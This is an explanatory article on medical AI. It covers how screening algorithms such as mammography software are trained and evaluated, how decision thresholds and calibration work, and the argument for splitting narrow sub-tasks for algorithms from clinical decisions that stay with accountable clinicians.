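# Clinicians in charge of medical algorithms: dividing the work, checking the output, and updating models when equipment or definitions change

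## How a medical algorithm works and how its accuracy is measured

A medical algorithm, also called a model, is software trained on past cases to turn a patient's data into a score, a measurement, a category or text. One algorithm grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, another estimates a hospital patient's chance of deteriorating, and a third marks possible cancers on an X-ray. Most do a single narrow job many thousands of times, while a clinician decides what happens to the patient. The safety of this arrangement depends partly on how often the algorithm is right. Medicine has several ways to measure this, and they can give conflicting results.

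Breast screening shows how a medical algorithm usually works. A woman without symptoms has a mammogram, in which a radiographer takes two X-ray images of each breast. The images may then pass to an algorithm such as Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains that the software searches all four images for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions, combines its findings into suspicious regions, and scores each region from 1 to 100. It then uses a look-up table, which the company does not publish, to convert the highest region score into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* reports that the scale is set so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score, which makes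 the examination score closer to a rank than to a probability.

Turning a score into a category requires a decision threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as positive. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German screening unit used a version of the software that put an examination in the top category if a region scored 60 or more. Radiologists still have to read the images. In the programme behind *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, two radiologists independently classed every mammogram as normal or abnormal, and the most experienced screening radiologist settled their disagreements. An abnormal verdict led to recall, meaning that the woman returned to a breast unit for further tests.

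The women who get a high score from the software are often not the ones radiologists recall. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* compared Transpara's scores with Australian radiologists' decisions about the same women, all screened for the first time in 2017. The software gave 798 women a score of 10 and, for technical reasons, produced no score for another 296. The radiologists recalled 728 women, but only about 265 women both scored 10 and were recalled. Determining which result was right for the women flagged by only one method requires evidence independent of both the software and the first reading.

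### Training, testing and deployment

That outside answer is called the reference standard. It is the test, expert judgement or follow-up that counts as correct when someone trains or tests an algorithm. For breast cancer, it is usually a biopsy, together with a period of follow-up for women whose mammograms looked clear. The answer for a single case is called its label. Reference standards have flaws, and these carry over to the algorithms trained on them.

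The manufacturer trains the model. Developers collect past cases with their labels, and the software computes a score for each one. A training procedure then compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's internal parameters, often millions of numbers, so that the next score is slightly closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. For version 1.7 of Transpara, the collection held more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. ScreenPoint, the manufacturer, does not disclose the details, which is normal for a commercial product, so hospitals that buy the software cannot inspect the cases used to train it.

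An algorithm can learn any pattern that separates the labels, whether or not the pattern makes medical sense. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines, which staff tend to use for patients too ill to move. Such a shortcut improves accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data but may fail at another.

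Algorithms therefore have to be tested on cases that were not used in training, preferably from other institutions. The manufacturer runs the first tests, and independent researchers sometimes run more. Testing at outside institutions was rare when Kelly and colleagues wrote. They cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of imaging algorithms had done it. They proposed that each healthcare provider keep its own test set, a representative sample of local patients that developers could not train on. A hospital with such a set can compare competing products on its own patients.

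Before a hospital in the United States deploys a medical algorithm, the manufacturer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide to the data by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the list had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA granted 42 of these authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the list is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly from AI-related terms in published summaries and from device classifications.

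The hospital or screening programme decides whether to install a product, which machines send it data, and who sees the output and when. The clinician makes the decisions about each patient. The manufacturer normally supplies a default threshold, but some products and programmes allow a different one.

Most medical algorithms on the market are fixed after training. Their parameters do not change with use, so the software does not learn when a radiologist overrules it. It changes only when the manufacturer issues a new version and the hospital installs it. The German unit ran version 1.7.3, which according to the manufacturer contains the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, used by researchers in a large Swedish trial. Developers can learn from the software's use if someone reports the results to them. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*,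 for instance, the researchers reported to ScreenPoint every cancer the software had missed, as part of quality assurance. Such reports may shape a later version but do not change the installed one. Because the algorithm is fixed, a hospital knows that the product it tested in March is the same one it runs in November. However, the algorithm also does not adjust when the data around it change, a problem known as dataset shift.

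### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer according to the reference standard. An algorithm flags some of the women as positive.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the algorithm flags. If it screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a sensitivity of 90% means it finds 54 of the cancers and misses 6. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the algorithm clears. At 95% specificity, it clears 9,443 of the 9,940 women without cancer and raises a false alarm for the other 497.

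The algorithm flags 551 women in total. If the programme calls all of them back, its recall rate, the share of screened people who return for further tests, is 5.5%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 54 out of 551, or about 10%.

So an algorithm that is right about 95% of healthy women is still wrong about nine in ten of the women it flags. Because there are some 166 healthy women for each woman with cancer, even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than correct detections. In a clinic where 600 of 10,000 women have cancer, the same algorithm would find 540 cancers and raise 470 false alarms, a predictive value of 53%. The rarity of cancer affects human readers in the same way. Of the 728 women whom the Australian radiologists recalled, 67 (9%) had cancer that the mammogram had shown.

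Sensitivity depends heavily on which cases a study counts. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 87.5% for the average human reader, while *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports 48.0% for two human readers with arbitration. This does not mean the second group of radiologists was half as good, because the first figure comes from a test set in which more than a quarter of the breasts had cancer and the second from 45,602 women at two screening centres. Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. A study that counts every cancer diagnosed in the years after a clear mammogram will include some that were not yet visible, which lowers the measured sensitivity.

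A comparison between two methods is fair when both are tested on the same patients and against the same reference standard. The study of the two screening centres met that condition. When an algorithm replaced the second human reader, sensitivity was 49.2%, which differed from the result with two human readers by 1.2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Specificity was 96.8% with the algorithm and 96.5% with two human readers.

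### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity and specificity describe an algorithm at one threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer women count as positive, which reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The table applies three invented thresholds to the same 10,000 women, and the middle row is the example above.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Recall rate | Positive predictive value |
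|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 97% | 48 | 12 | 298 | 3.5% | 14% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 | 5.5% | 10% |
| Lower | 95% | 90% | 57 | 3 | 994 | 10.5% | 5% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one finds 6 more cancers but adds 199 false alarms, about 33 for each extra cancer. Lowering the threshold again finds 3 more cancers and adds 497 false alarms, about 166 for each. Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how much anxiety, biopsy and clinic time one earlier diagnosis is worth, and that judgement can't be derived from training data.

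Real products also trade sensitivity against specificity as the threshold changes. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a threshold of 4.5 gave the algorithm a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of about 79%, equal to the average human reader's. At 10.5, the specificity rose to 87.9% and the sensitivity fell to the human level of about 87.5%. Depending on the threshold, the same software could therefore miss fewer cancers than the average human reader or raise fewer false alarms.

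A higher detection rate is weak evidence of a better algorithm without the recall rate, because a lower threshold would also raise detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports both rates for 115,973 cases. The algorithm detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54, with recall rates of 6.5% and 5.5%, so about 14% of the women flagged by each had cancer. If the algorithm had differed from the reader only in using a lower threshold, its share should have been lower, so the extra cancers seem to reflect a real difference in ability.

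A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. Kelly and colleagues cite an algorithm for abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. At the lowest specificity, the algorithm would have flagged more than four in ten normal X-rays as abnormal.

### Discrimination and calibration

To measure accuracy without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank diseased cases above healthy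 ones.

An algorithm with a good AUC can still miss many cancers at the threshold in use. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, an algorithm had an AUC of 0.856. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it found 271 of 454 cancers, a sensitivity of 59.7%, and wrongly flagged 28 of 454 women without cancer, a specificity of 93.8%. The study design also inflated the positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who had cancer. It was 91% because half the women in the study had cancer. With 60 cancers among 10,000 women, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value between 5% and 6%.

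The AUC also takes no account of whether the scores are believable as risks. That is the business of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. Imagine a model that predicts kidney failure within five years for 1,000 patients at a clinic:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Cases predicted | Cases observed | Observed frequency |
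|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 16 | 8 | 1% |
| 150 | 20% | 30 | 15 | 10% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 20 | 40% |

The model ranks these patients well, with an AUC of 0.85, but every predicted risk is twice the true risk. If the clinic refers patients to a specialist at a risk of 15% or more, it would refer 200 people based on the predicted risks but only 50 based on the true ones. Halving each prediction would correct the error without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. This kind of adjustment is called recalibration. It changes how scores are converted to risks but not the patterns the model has learned. A model can also fail in the opposite way. One that gave all 1,000 patients the clinic's average risk of 4.3% would be correct for the group as a whole but useless for choosing among them, with an AUC of 0.5.

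Clinicians need discrimination to decide whom to see first, and calibration to compare a risk with a fixed threshold or quote it to a patient. Makers of mammography software can make claims about both. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reproduces the risk bands that ScreenPoint supplies with Transpara: low for scores up to 42, intermediate from 43 to 74, and elevated from 75 to 98. The company expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the three bands, respectively. A hospital can check those figures by counting the cancers in each band. If it found only 80 per 1,000 in the elevated band, the company's figure would be wrong for the hospital's patients, but the software might still rank their mammograms as well as ever. A population in which cancer is half as common could produce much the same result.

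## The difference between a sub-task and a clinical decision

A sub-task is a job with a defined input, a defined output and an answer that someone can check. Scoring a mammogram is a sub-task, and a hospital can check Transpara's risk bands by counting cancers. A clinical decision is the choice of what to do for a particular patient, and a named professional is responsible for it. Whether a frail woman of 84 with a high score should have a biopsy is a clinical decision. Counting cancers would not show whether she should have one.

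*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that most of the AI tools the FDA has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks. It also discusses the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before the US Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Prescribing is ordinarily considered a clinical decision, so the bill raises the question of how to distinguish sub-tasks from decisions and why AI should be limited to sub-tasks.

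### Tests for a job that an algorithm can take over

A job is fit to hand over when it has a defined input, a defined output, an answer that someone can check, enough cases to measure errors, limited consequences from an error, and a clear hand-off to whoever acts on the result.

When a sub-task has a defined input, staff can tell whether a case fits it before they run the software. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A department that knows this can keep blurred scans away from the tool, because radiographers can recognise them. Nobody can write a rule for excluding cases when the input is as loose as "everything relevant about the patient".

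The output of a sub-task should be a number on a known scale, an outline on an image or a category from a fixed list. Two clinicians who receive a score of 8 have received the same information, and an auditor can tally thousands of such scores. A reader has to interpret a paragraph of advice before anyone can mark it right or wrong.

Checking the answer requires a reference standard that is independent of the algorithm and available soon enough to be useful. A biopsy result takes days. A cancer that the software missed may take two years to be detected, but a programme can still count such errors. If a patient turns down surgery, nobody will ever learn whether that patient would have lived longer with it.

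Volume matters because it takes many cases to estimate an error rate precisely. Suppose an algorithm truly finds 90% of cancers. A programme that screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, can estimate that figure only to within about 8 percentage points. With 100,000 women, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points. Error rates are much harder to measure for rare tasks. If a hospital uses a tool on 30 patients in a year and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

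The harm an error does depends on what happens next. A false flag takes a few minutes to resolve if it prompts a second look at an image, but would do great harm if it started chemotherapy. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a paper on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends that anyone who sets an action threshold state what happens above and below it, how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable, how often to repeat the test, and whether the action is reversible.

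A hand-off is clear when everyone knows who receives the output, when they receive it, and what to do if there is none. Transpara occasionally produces no score, and a programme that relied on the scores would need a rule for reading those mammograms. The timing matters because clinicians may read an image differently if they see the score first. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ways these arrangements vary, including who has control, how far the two tasks overlap, and the order in which the human and the machine contribute.

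Components that work well individually can perform badly together if the hand-offs between them are poor. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) cites a Stanford study that combined the best individual AI agents, programs that each handled part of the diagnosis, and found that accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.7%. A hospital that buys the best product for each step therefore still has to test the whole sequence.

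None of the six conditions is about how hard the job is. Reading a mammogram meets all six even though it takes years to learn, while asking a patient whether he would rather die at home takes no technical skill and meets almost none.

### What a decision adds

To make a clinical decision, a clinician weighs the findings against the alternatives, the risks of each and what the patient wants. The threshold model, a standard model in medical decision theory, shows how these factors enter the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of acting if she has it, and *H* the harm of acting if she does not. Acting is better when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

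Suppose two women each have a 4% chance of cancer. One considers the benefit of finding a cancer now to be 49 times as great as the harm of a needless biopsy, so her threshold for having a biopsy is 1/50, or 2%, and she should have one. The other has already had several biopsies and puts the ratio at 9, so her threshold is 10% and she should wait. An algorithm could correctly estimate both women's risk at 4% without determining whether either should have a biopsy. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences, and reformulate it to take account of them.

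Accurate detection may not help the patient. After treating a woman for ovarian cancer, doctors can monitor her blood for CA-125, a marker that tends to rise before symptoms return. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which detecting the rise earlier led to earlier chemotherapy but not to longer survival. An algorithm that predicted the rise even earlier could be more accurate than the blood test without helping patients any more than the test does.

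Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School base their account of the doctor's role on this difference between finding and acting. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. Managing a patient's care is different, in their view, because it has no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the populations that researchers studied, but real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial did not measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has to be accountable for the decision to deviate.

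Doctors usually experience finding and acting as a single step. *AI in medical diagnosis* (Göndöcs and Dörfler, 2024) reports interviews with 17 dermatologists about how they diagnose melanoma and how they would use AI to do it. It distinguishes a prediction, which amounts to a preliminary diagnosis, from a judgement, which produces the final one. A dermatologist working alone does both together. The interviewees described looking for patterns of colour and structure while also taking in the whole patient, and one said that even a patient's anxiety might influence the final judgement. When software supplies the prediction, the two become separate steps, and the doctor has to learn to work from a prediction they did not make.

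Eleven of the dermatologists thought of AI as a tool for well-structured tasks, three as an assistant that prepares material for them, and three as a colleague to test an opinion with. The three who chose "colleague" had one to three years' experience. All 17 said the physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it, although one speculated that AI might someday be able to take responsibility. None had used AI with patients, and 11 worked at a private clinic where Göndöcs was operational director. The interviews are better evidence of how dermatologists think about their work than of how they would behave when using the software.

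One dermatologist's answer complicates the division between prediction and judgement. She said that if the AI called a mole a melanoma and she thought it was something less dangerous, she would "go for safety" and cut it out. That is reasonable, because melanoma can kill. But if she always does this, she can add excisions to those the software triggers but never prevent one. Whoever set the software's threshold therefore partly decides how many harmless moles she removes.

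### The decision inside a threshold

Choosing a decision threshold is a clinical decision because it trades one kind of harm against another. In the invented screening programme of 10,000 women, choosing the middle threshold means judging that finding one more cancer is worth 33 false alarms but not 166. A manufacturer that supplies this threshold as the default makes that judgement for every hospital that doesn't change it.

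In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Birch, Creel and colleagues consider built-in thresholds ethically problematic because patients weigh false positives against false negatives differently, and a fixed threshold imposes one weighting on all of them. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022) warns that if developers build an ethical balance into the product, doctors may conclude that no further ethical thinking is needed, leaving the designers to set the balance between missed disease and false alarms.

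Choosing a threshold with a statistical formula still involves judgement. One common method picks the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the invented programme, the middle and lower thresholds tie at 0.85, although the lower one finds only a few more cancers but raises hundreds more false alarms. They can tie because the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, however rare the disease. Anyone who uses it to choose a threshold for a rare cancer therefore accepts many false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

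Hospitals can at least choose an alert threshold openly. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme called PREDICT, whose developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several thresholds would have produced, along with its sensitivity and positive predictive value. The team then chooses a threshold it considers accurate enough and workable.

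Leaving the choice to each patient is harder in screening. A kidney specialist can tell a patient that the risk of kidney failure is 20% and discuss what to do, if the model is well calibrated. A screening programme cannot hold 10,000 such conversations before anyone reads the mammograms, so it has to use one threshold for everybody. The objection from Birch and colleagues is weaker there if a woman who is called back can still discuss the next step and refuse it, but stronger if the software reports only "positive" or "negative", because neither she nor her doctor can then tell whether she was just over the threshold.

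### Five hard cases

Cardiologists often summarise the heart's pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Software can measure it from an ultrasound by tracing the inner wall of the ventricle when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, then estimating the two volumes. If they are 120 and 54 millilitres, the ejection fraction is 66/120, or 55%. The input and output are well defined, hospitals do the measurement in large numbers, and a second expert or an MRI scan can check it. But experts' own tracings of the same heart often differ by several percentage points, so the reference standard is also imprecise. This matters near a cut-off. An ejection fraction of 35% or less is one of the usual criteria for implanting a defibrillator, and a reading of 34% may be indistinguishable from one of 37%. Software that reports "34%" has done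 a sub-task, but if it reported "eligible for a defibrillator", it would hide the uncertainty and start making the clinical decision.

**Choosing which mammograms get a second radiologist.** Suppose a programme sends only mammograms with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, to two readers, and gives the rest to one. For 10,000 women, the number of readings falls from 20,000 to about 11,000. The software does the same job as before, but its errors are harder to see, because nobody learns what a second radiologist would have noticed in the mammograms read only once. To check for missed cancers, the programme can count interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which are diagnosed before the next round. It can also send a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second reader. Setting the rule means deciding how much detection to risk to save a given amount of radiologists'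 time. That decision affects thousands of women, even though nobody makes it at a patient's side, and the programme's clinical leaders should answer for it. Once they have made it, applying the rule to each mammogram is a sub-task.

**Eye screening with automatic referral.** In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that grades photographs of the retina in adults with diabetes. No specialist has to interpret the result, which is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year. Grading does well on the tests for a sub-task, although it looks like a clinical decision. Specialists can grade the same photographs, there are many patients, and a mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary eye examination. The next year's test usually offers another chance to catch a missed case, because the disease tends to progress slowly. Clinicians made the clinical decision in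 advance when they agreed that anyone with more than mild disease should see a specialist. The specialist and the patient then decide on treatment. It is a problem if staff take a negative result to mean the eyes are healthy, because the system looks only for diabetic eye disease. A patient with new symptoms needs an examination whatever the photographs show.

An intensive-care alarm uses heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next few hours, and sounds when the risk passes a threshold. Checking whether an alarm was correct is hard, because if a doctor responds by giving fluids and the patient stays well, the record looks the same whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. Counting an alarm as correct only if the patient deteriorated would therefore make a useful alarm look worse than it is. The threshold depends on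 who is available to respond. One of the measures in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* is the number needed to alert, which is the number of alarms for each true case. A value of 3 means that two alarms in three are false, which a unit with one nurse for each patient may tolerate more easily than a ward with one nurse for eight. This evidence is enough to use the alarm as a prompt to look at the patient, because looking takes little time and a clinician then decides what to do, but it is not enough to use the alarm as a trigger for giving a drug.

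Proposing a diagnosis from the whole record fails several of the tests for a sub-task, however good the language model is. Records have no fixed contents, and they already reflect what clinicians suspect. For example, a request for a scan of the lung arteries strongly suggests that someone suspected a clot. The output may be one disease, a ranked list or an essay, and some patients never receive a confirmed diagnosis to check it against.

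Performance also depends on the stage at which someone consults the model. Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model was 78% accurate on complex diagnostic cases. In the same month, Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) described a test of 21 language models by the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The models were good at reaching a final diagnosis but poor at early, open-ended reasoning. Stronger models have appeared since, and that gap may have narrowed. Even a correct diagnosis may not be what the doctor most needs. Narang (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, notes that emergency doctors mainly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Rodman suggests to Narang that a model could serve as "a second set of eyes". That use is closer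 to a sub-task, especially if the model only lists serious conditions that the team has not yet considered, because a clinician can check a short list and discard it with little effort.

### The argument for clinician-led decisions

The case for giving sub-tasks to algorithms and leaving decisions to clinicians rests on four premises:

1. People can verify an algorithm's work on a narrow task far more easily than on a whole decision.
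2. Decisions need facts and values that the algorithm does not have.
3. Someone must be accountable for a decision, and an algorithm cannot be.
4. A clinician with the algorithm does at least as well as the algorithm alone.

The American Medical Association (AMA) reaches the same conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians "have to be in the loop". Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue the opposite in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They contend that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to provide better care in these areas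 than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they predict that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Both sides have something at stake. The AMA represents US doctors, whose work is in question, while Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, in which Vinod Khosla has invested along with OpenAI.

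Their essay challenges the premise about verification, because researchers can test whole decisions as well as narrow tasks by randomly assigning patients to a doctor or an AI system and comparing the results. Medical Economics describes a 2023 trial that did this for insulin. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI system reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. This is good evidence for handing over that job, but the decision is unusually easy to measure, since doctor and patient can agree on a blood sugar target and find out within days whether the dose achieves it. Once a clinician has set the target, adjusting the dose meets most of the tests for a sub-task.

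Most of the evidence in the *JAMA* essay is less direct. It comes largely from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges, and much of it measures steps in care rather than patients' health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine has often improved such steps without helping patients. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. So the premise holds in a weaker form. Researchers can verify decisions, but they need trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients, and few exist.

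The premise about facts and values is clearly true of an algorithm that sees only four X-ray images. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* says that most algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. A language model that talks to patients is a harder case, because it can ask them what they prefer. Medical Economics describes 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged how well Google's AMIE system and human doctors drew out patients' complaints. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time and the human doctors 50%. Doctors also tend not to state their own values. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that evaluating AI is an opportunity to make those values explicit so that others can examine them.

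A defender of clinician-led decisions can answer that knowing what a patient values does not settle how much it should count against a medical risk. If that weighting is built into software, a developer who will never meet the patient has chosen it. This argument is strong against a fixed weighting but weaker against a system that works through the decision with each patient. The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Emanuel and colleagues include treatment that follows guidelines among the tasks at which AI excels, whereas Parsons and Rodman think that good doctors often depart from guidelines. A fair comparison of AI and doctors would have to judge these departures by what happened to the patients, because counting them all as errors would favour the AI by design, and excusing them all would make it impossible to identify bad doctors.

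Parsons and Rodman argue that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". In the passages that UVA Research News quotes, they say that a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. Researchers could test this claim about behaviour.

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that this kind of accountability can be unfair and unsafe. In one example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor cannot see how the tool reached its result and has little time to investigate,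 yet is ultimately responsible for the tool's safety.

The best reply is to divide responsibility the same way as the work. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that an AMA brief of November 2026 gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Under such a division, the manufacturer and the hospital would be responsible for whether the nodule classifier is as accurate as they say, and the endocrinologist for what to do about this patient's nodule. Parsons and Rodman's own standard also favours this division, since they consider ownership real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. That standard rules out a doctor who approves hundreds of outputs without time to think about them.

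Accountability could also work without a clinician in each case. Bressman has proposed regulating generative AI like a human clinician, with a licence and supervision. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Emanuel and two co-authors endorse this approach. A regulator can withdraw a licence, and a court can order a company to pay damages. Repeat prescriptions would be a natural place to start. Another Penn LDI article describes renewing a stable, long-term medicine as high-volume work with a lower risk than diagnosis or surgery, but recommends caution because prescribing authority has until now required years of training and a formal licence. The renewal itself is a good candidate under the six tests, but calling the treatment "stable" is a clinical decision, because someone has to establish that the patient's condition, other medicines and wishes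 have not changed since the last prescription.

Whether a clinician with an algorithm does at least as well as the algorithm alone is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example of how the two together could do better. An AI tool finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, but they miss different ones. If their misses were unrelated, radiologists would find 4.5 of the 5 nodules in every 100 that the tool missed, and the pair could reach 99.5%.

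That result assumes the radiologists accept every nodule the tool correctly finds. If they wrongly dismissed 6 of its 95 correct findings and added their own 4.5, the pair would find 93.5%, which is worse than the tool alone. Emanuel and colleagues believe this usually happens once AI is consistently better than people, and they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments as evidence. Radiologists might still help by removing false alarms, a benefit that a comparison of sensitivity alone would not show.

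If the premise proves false for a particular sub-task, the other three can still hold. A screening programme that found its graders were making an eye-screening algorithm less accurate could remove them from grading and still leave treatment decisions to the specialist and the patient. Nobody can say whether the clinician improves those decisions until researchers choose an outcome to measure, and two patients with the same disease may want different outcomes.

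## Ways to divide work between algorithm and clinician

A hospital that gives a sub-task to an algorithm must still decide who looks at each case, in what order, and who prevails when the software and the clinician disagree. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read each case and settle doubtful ones at a consensus meeting. The table shows six ways to add software to this process.

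| Design | Who looks, and in what order | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | The software scores every case first. The score determines how many radiologists read it, or how soon. | The radiologists decide. |
| Marking suspicious areas | A radiologist reads with the software's marks on the screen, or reveals them after a first look. | The radiologist accepts or dismisses each mark. |
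| Independent second reader | A radiologist and the software each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. | Another radiologist or a consensus meeting decides. |
| Safety net | Radiologists read first. The software raises an alert only if they call a suspicious case normal. | The radiologist reconsiders, or colleagues review the case. |
| Deferral | The software sees every case first, answers some and passes the uncertain ones to a clinician. | None arises, because only one of them decides each case. |
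| Automatic clearance | The software sees every case first and reports the low-risk ones as normal. Radiologists read the rest. | No radiologist sees a cleared case, so a disagreement never comes to light. |

### Marks, second readers and safety nets

Having the algorithm mark findings for the clinician changes the routine least and has the longest history. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, write that the marking software of the early 2000s produced so many false marks that it failed to improve accuracy in a large study of ordinary practice. Newer products have revived the design. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a Spanish programme in which radiologists see Transpara's findings as they read and make the final decision on recall. Marking also works on live video.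 Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which marking raised the share with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

Using the software as an independent second reader saves more work, because it replaces a radiologist. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study compared several combinations of readers on the same 58,344 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The radiologists could not see the software's results. Any examination that scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged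 it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Sending every disagreement to a meeting uses up some of the time saved. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. They simulated a rule under which the software replaced the second radiologist only when it agreed with the first that the woman need not return. Combining this rule with a live safety net would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% and left the recall rate almost unchanged. The number of human readings would have fallen by 31% if one radiologist settled each disputed case, but by only 19% if three did.

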